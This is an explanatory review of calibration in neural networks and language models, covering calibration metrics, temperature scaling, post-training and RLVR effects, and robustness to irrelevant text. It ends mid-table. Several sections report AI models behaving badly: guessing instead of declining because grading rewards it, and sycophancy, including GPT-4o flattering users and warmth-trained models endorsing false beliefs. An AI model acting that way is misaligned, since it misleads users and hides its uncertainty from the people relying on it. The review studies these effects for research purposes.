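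The confidence computed from a model's token probabilities can depend on the text placed before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token confidence after the bare question separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' stated percentages did, but token confidence after the original prompt separated them better.

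Agreement among repeated answers has a different weakness, because a model can repeat the same misconception every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Of the models' 17 wrong answers, six were repeated in all three further attempts. Stated confidence did much better in that test, but it may not do so on harder questions. On 50 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, while stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to withhold. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance.

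### Three measures that can disagree

Let cᵢ be the confidence of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over bins b

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

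The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the same metric as the AUC that Zech and colleagues used for pneumonia, applied here to right and wrong answers. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

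Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% | Always 95% | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| C | 70% | 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest, and right that often on each half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Replacing A with B worsens calibration as measured by ECE but improves the Brier score, and confidence still separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. Any claim that a model's confidence has become less reliable therefore needs to specify the measure used.

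B has the better Brier score because the score also depends on accuracy. For a model that always gives the same confidence q and has accuracy a, the score is a(1 − a) + (a − q)². The first term is 0.21 for A and 0.16 for B. The second term penalises B's overconfidence, but adds only 0.0225 to its score.

A and C have the same ECE, though C is far more useful. Suppose a person can check and correct half of 100 answers. With C, they check the 50 answers given with 50% confidence, and 5 errors remain among the others. B's confidence doesn't help them choose which answers to check, so about 10 errors remain, even though B is more accurate than C.

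### The finding that made the problem known

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with larger networks of their time. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true class. Like the Brier score, it measures both accuracy and calibration, and lower is better.

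| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 55.1% | 0.049 | 1.66 | 0.020 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 72.0% | 0.150 | 1.34 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-110 | 72.2% | 0.165 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-40 | 73.6% | 0.104 | 1.01 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-110, trained with random layers skipped | 75.1% | 0.127 | 1.12 | 0.010 |

Measured by ECE, calibration clearly declined in absolute terms. ResNet-110 was 17 points more accurate than LeNet, but its calibration error was more than three times as large. By log loss, all four newer networks were better than LeNet. The two most accurate of those four also had the lowest ECE among them, so even here higher accuracy did not consistently come with worse calibration.

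Their explanation starts from the training objective, which is the same log loss. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network is then just as confident on new images, where it makes many more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose.

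Guo and colleagues write that they cannot claim causality, but some of their experiments changed one thing at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its errors and raised its ECE. So did adding batch normalization, a technique that keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale, to a small network. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. A developer who chose the penalty by accuracy alone would therefore have ended up with worse calibration than a stronger penalty would have given, as Premise 2 requires. These experiments support the premise better than the comparison with LeNet, which differs from the newer networks in many ways.

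#### Temperature scaling

The repair they recommend uses a single number. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a temperature T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over classes j

With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 93.6% when the temperature T is 1 and 73.6% when T is 2. Changing T doesn't reorder the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. This cut ResNet-110's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, which is lower than LeNet's after the same treatment. The newer network's raw confidence was less well calibrated than LeNet's, but this was easy to correct.

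### Newer architectures and the supposed trade-off

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 180 image models from 16 families. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated, and they kept their advantage over older networks after temperature scaling. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets depend on, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the difference. The amount of pretraining data apparently doesn't explain it. For one BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images.

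Within most model families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, and longer pretraining had the same effect on BiT. Scaling up one design can therefore improve accuracy while making calibration somewhat worse. A change of design can improve both, so higher accuracy does not always come with worse calibration.

Within a model family, the gain in accuracy may also outweigh the loss in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, when users could set aside low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of cases.

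The improvement did not continue in later models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, which was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet, and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer that was 81.8% accurate. ConvNeXt was underconfident, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) had already reported of many recent models, including Vision Transformers. Temperature scaling reversed the order, lowering ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues tested only six models on ImageNet and did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data or training techniques that discourage extreme confidence. On four medical image datasets, ConvNeXt and the older ResNet were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. The relation between accuracy and calibration thus seems to depend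 on the training recipe and the data, so results from one generation of models don't reliably predict results for the next.

### Calibration on shifted data

Temperature scaling makes many of these differences look unimportant, but T is fitted to one dataset. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling on images with 80 combinations of distortion and severity, and on Criteo, a dataset of online advertising records, after replacing some of its entries at random. They also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. The table gives the median ECE on the altered data.

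| Data | No repair | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, distorted | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo, entries replaced | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped on most distorted images, though less as the distortion grew, and it made calibration worse on Criteo. Its effect varies because T corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the data used to choose it, and the gap on other data can differ in size or direction. Suppose an underconfident model is right on 90% of ordinary images with an average confidence of 80%, and temperature scaling raises that confidence to 90%. On blurred images, its accuracy falls to 70%, while its average confidence falls to 72% without scaling and 84% with it. Scaling has then closed a 10-point gap on ordinary images but widened the gap on blurred images from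 2 points to 14.

Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in EVA, one of their newer models. At the two highest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Without recalibration, the newer models' ECE fell as distortion increased, which they describe as improved robustness. That description seems too generous, because they also attribute the fall to confidence rising relative to accuracy, which partly offset the models' initial underconfidence. Offsetting errors can lower ECE without making confidence any more informative. When they fine-tuned the models on skin images, ECE rose with distortion again, including for ConvNeXt.

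Good calibration on familiar data predicts good calibration on new data in some comparisons but not others. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty with the same kind of network and found that it usually did not. Minderer and colleagues found that it did across different architectures, and that the larger models in most families were better calibrated under shift than the smaller ones. Choosing between architectures by their results on familiar data can therefore improve calibration on new data, as well as accuracy.

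Language models show a similar loss of calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.176 on in-distribution questions and 0.305 on out-of-distribution ones, using a signal that combines stated confidence with agreement among answers. Fine-tuning for better calibration reduced these figures to 0.097 and 0.182, so the error on out-of-distribution questions was still nearly twice as large. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not work under another, even when the questions stayed the same.

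### Faults in the measure itself

ECE depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 60% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and gives the other half with 80% confidence and is right on 60%. With separate bins for the two groups, ECE is 0.20. With a single bin for both, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that this kind of cancellation caused ECE to underestimate calibration error with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used.

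Using more bins creates the opposite problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance. In a bin of ten answers, the average gap is about 0.11 for a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time, and about 0.06 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated, although both are perfectly calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that this bias could reverse a trend. Among their BiT models, ECE either rose or fell with accuracy, depending on the number of bins. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimator that replaces the bins with a fitted classifier, but the estimator's accuracy depends on how good that classifier is.

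For language models, the text before the answer can affect measured calibration more than the method of estimating ECE. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities, changing the estimation method moved the difference in ECE between the two by at most 0.027 on average, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287.

A more basic fault is that ECE can improve just because accuracy does. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05, even though it is still 95% confident in every wrong answer. If a model is underconfident, higher accuracy alone raises its ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tested for this effect in pairs of open language models, such as small and large versions of the same model. The larger the difference in accuracy, the larger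 the more accurate model's ECE advantage tended to be (correlation −0.67).

Three methods of comparing the models control for accuracy. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. In the third, both models rate the same set of answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these methods reversed the ranking given by ordinary expected calibration error (ECE).

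These reversals don't prove that the stronger models were worse calibrated, because the reweighting can create an error where there was none. A model that is right on 90% of questions and always gives 90% as its confidence has an ECE of 0. Reweighting its answers to 70% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.20, while a weaker model that is right on 70% of questions and always gives 70% keeps an ECE of 0. The stronger model has the higher ECE only because its confidence matched its original accuracy. The results of Yang and colleagues do support treating a lower ECE in a more accurate model as weak evidence of better-judged confidence, and separately comparing how confident each model is when it is wrong.

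## Side effects of training on human preferences and automatic rewards

Some developers publish versions of a language model from before and after post-training, so researchers can measure how post-training affects calibration. These comparisons provide clear evidence that calibration gets worse in absolute terms while accuracy rises. The evidence about reinforcement learning alone is weaker.

### Calibration before and after post-training

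OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and used the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as its confidence. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it, while average accuracy across a set of exams hardly changed, going from 73.7% to 74.0%. Post-training did greatly improve GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, although OpenAI did not check the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions.

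*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison for six open models. The table gives MMLU results for the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model, tested with identical prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.066 → 0.118 | 0.171 → 0.189 |
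| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 → 0.080 | 0.123 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 → 0.240 | 0.171 → 0.239 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.040 → 0.113 | 0.114 → 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 → 0.384 | 0.197 → 0.381 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.103 → 0.223 | 0.142 → 0.226 |

Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both rose in all six pairs, by averages of 3.7 points and 0.131. The accuracy gains can't explain the rise in ECE, because higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. The Brier score also got worse in every pair, even though higher accuracy tends to improve it. This is the pattern Premise 2 requires, and it can't be seen from MMLU accuracy. In each family, calibration worsened less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

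Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations that involve preference training. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are right, so the language model learns to be confident. Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and neglects alternatives that could be correct.

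The chat format slightly worsens calibration. Putting the question in the template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns raised average accuracy by 1.1 points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are more confident in any answer that appears as their own. They placed each of the four options in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked.

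They therefore suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but three of every four answers in the test were wrong by design, so any method that lowered confidence in every answer would have lowered ECE too. The method still needs a test on answers the models chose themselves.

### Why ordinary training can produce calibration

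Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why pretrained models are calibrated. They measure confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. They ask a model each question 50 times and group the responses by meaning. The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the responses is the model's confidence.

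Their explanation starts from the log loss that pretraining minimizes. Suppose a model's largest group has a probability of 70% on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them. The model could multiply the probability of every response z in that group by the same factor and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) × e^τ for responses in the largest group, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) for the rest

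Setting τ = −0.44 lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the part of the loss that depends on this group's total probability from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn. This assumption is plausible, but theory only partly supports it.

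An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it starts to answer, how its responses will divide among meanings. Otherwise it doesn't know which way to shift the probability of the first word. This leads to three predictions:

- Pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they minimize a different loss.
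- Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, can also break it, because the model doesn't know its answer until it has finished reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so better pretraining can apparently make a model more accurate without worsening its calibration.

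Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that direct preference optimization rewards the model for raising the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Nothing in that objective ties either probability to how often the answer is right. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but it doesn't rule it out.

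Chain-of-thought made pretrained models underconfident on mathematics. For example, if a model gets the right answer in 30 of its 50 attempts at every problem and its wrong answers vary, its most common answer is always right but makes up only 60% of its responses. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems.

To test the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted this well were also better calibrated.

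### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

In RLVR, a program rewards correct answers and ignores confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied the effect on Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, the model writes a group of eight answers, and each earns 1 or 0. GRPO then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

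advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.58, whether the model was hesitant or certain.

During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues measure overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE computed only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table averages the paper's separate results for five mathematics benchmarks.

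| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 |

The paper's text attributes the two PCE figures to AIME 2024 alone, but its results table gives 0.431 and 0.505 for that competition, which has only 30 problems.

The rise in PCE is hard to interpret. By its definition, PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE, yet after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.263. Ma and colleagues must have calculated it differently, perhaps by averaging only over answers in the overconfident bins. In that case, a rise could mean that fewer answers were overconfident, but that those answers were overconfident by a larger amount. ECE improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

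The fall in AUROC on four of the five benchmarks is better evidence of a loss, though it is small. When Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence instead, AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

Two other experiments found little or no damage from RLVR:

- Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The Llama model's accuracy on it rose from 18.8% to 30.8%, but its average ECE over four question sets only rose from 0.173 to 0.186. For the Qwen and Mistral models, average ECE changed by less than 0.01.
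- Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on seven tasks. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 and AUROC stayed at about 0.81, although their abstract says that GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence.

Ma et al. and Xie et al. started from Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained, so these models may have had less calibration left to lose. For now, the evidence that RLVR alone makes models less calibrated is much weaker than the evidence that post-training as a whole does.

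#### Does the best solution have to be a single answer?

Ma and colleagues also present a proof that RLVR leads to "mode collapse", meaning that the model puts all its probability on one way of answering. The objective is the total probability of correct responses:

accuracy = Σ p(y), summed over the correct responses y

Putting a probability of 1 on one correct response maximizes this sum. But if there are two correct responses, giving each a probability of 0.5 also makes the sum 1. So the proof shows that at least one best solution uses a single response, but other best solutions may use several. Even a collapsed model's certainty would be justified on the problems it had learned to solve. Overconfidence arises when the model stays equally certain on new problems that it gets wrong.

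Training tends to make answers less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF produced much less varied output than supervised fine-tuning but generalised better to new kinds of input. So a model can lose variety without losing robustness. But the loss of variety does weaken confidence measures based on agreement between a model's answers. A right-or-wrong reward treats all wrong answers alike, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer, which then looks as certain as a right one.

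### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

An obvious remedy is to reward good calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward subtracts a Brier score:

reward = R − (q − R)², where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when it reports q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore earns more reward by reporting its confidence accurately and by being right more often. In principle, neither accuracy nor calibration has to be sacrificed for the other, and Damani and colleagues report that RLCR improves both.

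Ma and colleagues argue that such combined rewards do carry a cost. A model can lower its average confidence by giving its hesitant answers more often, but hesitant answers are also more often wrong. So when a model is overconfident, the training step that improves calibration points partly against the one that improves accuracy. Their formula for the overlap between the two steps is

overlap = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

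where ℓ is the calibration loss, c is the model's average confidence on a problem, and φ is the confidence of each answer. The first factor, ∂ℓ/∂c, is positive when the model is overconfident. The covariance is positive by assumption, meaning that right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones. The overlap is then negative, and the steps conflict.

The formula also holds the model's accuracy fixed when computing the calibration step, although becoming more accurate is another way to close the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the calculation includes this, and the loss depends only on the size of the gap, the covariance is replaced by Cov(R, φ) − Var(R), which is never positive when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the conflict disappears. The result therefore describes a difficulty for some training methods and doesn't show that a trade-off between accuracy and calibration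 is unavoidable.

Their method, DCPO, trains correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. The correctness reward adjusts only the answer tokens, and the calibration reward adjusts only the confidence tokens. The target for the confidence score combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers in its group. The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, averaged over the same five benchmarks.

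| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.44 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.26 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.13 |

DCPO improved calibration without reducing accuracy. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. It scored 3.9 points below GRPO with token probabilities but only 0.9 below GRPO when both models had to state their confidence. In the second comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate only on the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. However, RLCR can still reduce accuracy considerably. On one of the programming tests, accuracy was 32.0% with GRPO, 31.4% with DCPO and 26.7% with RLCR.

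Yu and colleagues change the answers instead of adding a stated confidence. Their method rewards right answers for agreeing with others in the group and wrong answers for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. Average ECE for the three models was 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 with ordinary RLVR. On HotpotQA, the method lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for Llama and about one point each for Qwen and Mistral.

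Supervised training after reinforcement learning may be the simplest way to repair calibration. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own correct answers and on examples of judging its own answers. Expected calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and average accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by 1.7 points. Using the model's own answers was important, because training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut its accuracy there from 92.5% to 83.1%. The training and the tests covered the same seven tasks, so these results don't show whether the calibration would carry over to other tasks.

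The repaired model was also easier to control. Xie and colleagues had each model look up information whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose how often the model looked up information.

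Rewarding a model for its own confidence had mixed effects on calibration in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025). On a set of easy science questions, expected calibration error (ECE) for a small Gemma model fell from 0.161 to 0.051 with reinforcement learning but rose to 0.188 with direct preference optimization. Both versions had about the same accuracy, so accuracy would have given little basis for choosing between them.

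### Why models guess

Scoring rules can also teach a model to answer when it should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60, with no false answers. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 despite giving 30 false answers.

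Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which holds exactly when p > t

With a threshold of 75%, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a 3-point penalty, the first model in the example would still score 60, and the second would score 70 − 90 = −20. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also published the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

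Like grading, pretraining leads models to give false answers, even when the training text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post about the research, stresses that a model can avoid such errors by declining to answer. Post-training is the natural place to teach this, but right-or-wrong grading discourages it.

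The argument is about which behavior would earn the most points, so it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause the guessing in released models. It applies most directly to RLVR, where the training reward usually follows the same right-or-wrong rule. It also explains less about calibration than about whether models decline to answer. A model that guesses and reports 25% confidence loses no points under this rule, which neither rewards nor penalizes overconfidence.

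AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 data sets of questions that have no known answer, lack necessary details or rest on false premises. Across the 20 models tested, extra training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Such training raises scores on standard mathematics tests, which can't show this loss.

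OpenAI's 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and gave false information on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If these percentages are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and got 64% of those right, while o1 attempted 63% and got 75% of those right. A user might still prefer o3 if they can easily check its answers, but would otherwise have reason to prefer o1.

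More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers it. According to the blog Live in the Future, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% and declined only about 6%. It also scored highest of the three on Artificial Analysis' general ability index. These models come from rival companies and all date from the first half of 2026, so the figures don't show a trend, but they do show that a model can have a leading headline score and still guess often.

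### Agreeing with the user

Preference training can also reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the cost of truth. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train such models. The paper also discusses the danger of an assistant that confirms a patient's irrational fears.

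OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later wrote that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode supports Premise 1, that developers select models by their headline scores, though user ratings mattered here as well as benchmarks.

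In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) produced a similar effect in controlled experiments. They trained five language models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and answering factual questions. The warm models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

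The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests, so the scores did not show a large loss. This is strong evidence for Premise 3, that a headline score can fail to show harm. It isn't a case of benchmark progress causing the harm, because the scores did not rise and the warmth training wasn't meant to raise them. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth directly, so the experiment also shows that this harm can occur without preference data.

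### Are newer models better calibrated than older ones?

A training stage can harm a model's calibration and still leave it better calibrated than the previous release. Post-training harmed GPT-4's calibration, but *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 more accurate and much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions for the US medical licensing exam. When the models gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

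Larger models show a similar but less certain advantage. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, average ECE fell from 0.163 for Qwen3 4B to 0.116 for the 30B version, and from 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.159 for the 12B version. But the larger models were also about 7 and 10 points more accurate, respectively, which in itself accounts for part of the difference in ECE. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.806 to 0.810 for Qwen and from 0.749 to 0.786 for Gemma.

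Developers' reports on current frontier models don't establish whether post-training still worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every family had results on dozens of benchmarks, but none had calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. In 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. If developers did the same for each new model, anyone could see whether post-training still has this effect and whether the calibration of released versions is improving.

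## Sensitivity to rewording and irrelevant text

Instability is how much a model's success on individual questions changes when something irrelevant changes. Any fall in average accuracy involves some instability, but a model can be very unstable while its average stays the same, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Gains and losses largely canceled out in this way between successive versions of Qwen.

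In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model each question many times, with and without irrelevant text, which gives it an accuracy on every question. Let Δᵢ be its accuracy on question i with the text minus its accuracy without it. They summarize these differences in three ways:

- Average change is the mean of Δᵢ over all N questions.
- Instability is (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|, the mean size of the change in either direction.
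- Worst-tenth loss is the mean fall over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ.

Suppose irrelevant text raises accuracy by 40 points on ten of 100 questions, lowers it by 40 points on another ten and doesn't change it on the other 80. The average change is zero, instability is 8% and accuracy on the worst tenth falls by 40 points. If the text instead lowered accuracy by 4 points on every question, the average and the worst tenth would both fall by 4 points, and instability would be only 4%.

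### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues made ten irrelevant texts of about 10,000 tokens each from random strings of three to eight letters, excluding common English words. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without irrelevant text and twice after each of the ten texts. The researchers turned reasoning off for most of the models and used the lowest setting for those where it can't be turned off.

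If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, its scores in two sets of 20 attempts typically differ by about 16 points. The worst tenth of questions will therefore include many whose scores fell only by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated the experiment using only answers given without the text, then subtracted the instability and loss that appeared by chance. On MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced GPT-5.5's worst-tenth loss from 20.6 points to 10.0.

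In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average change in points and the second is the corrected worst-tenth loss.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
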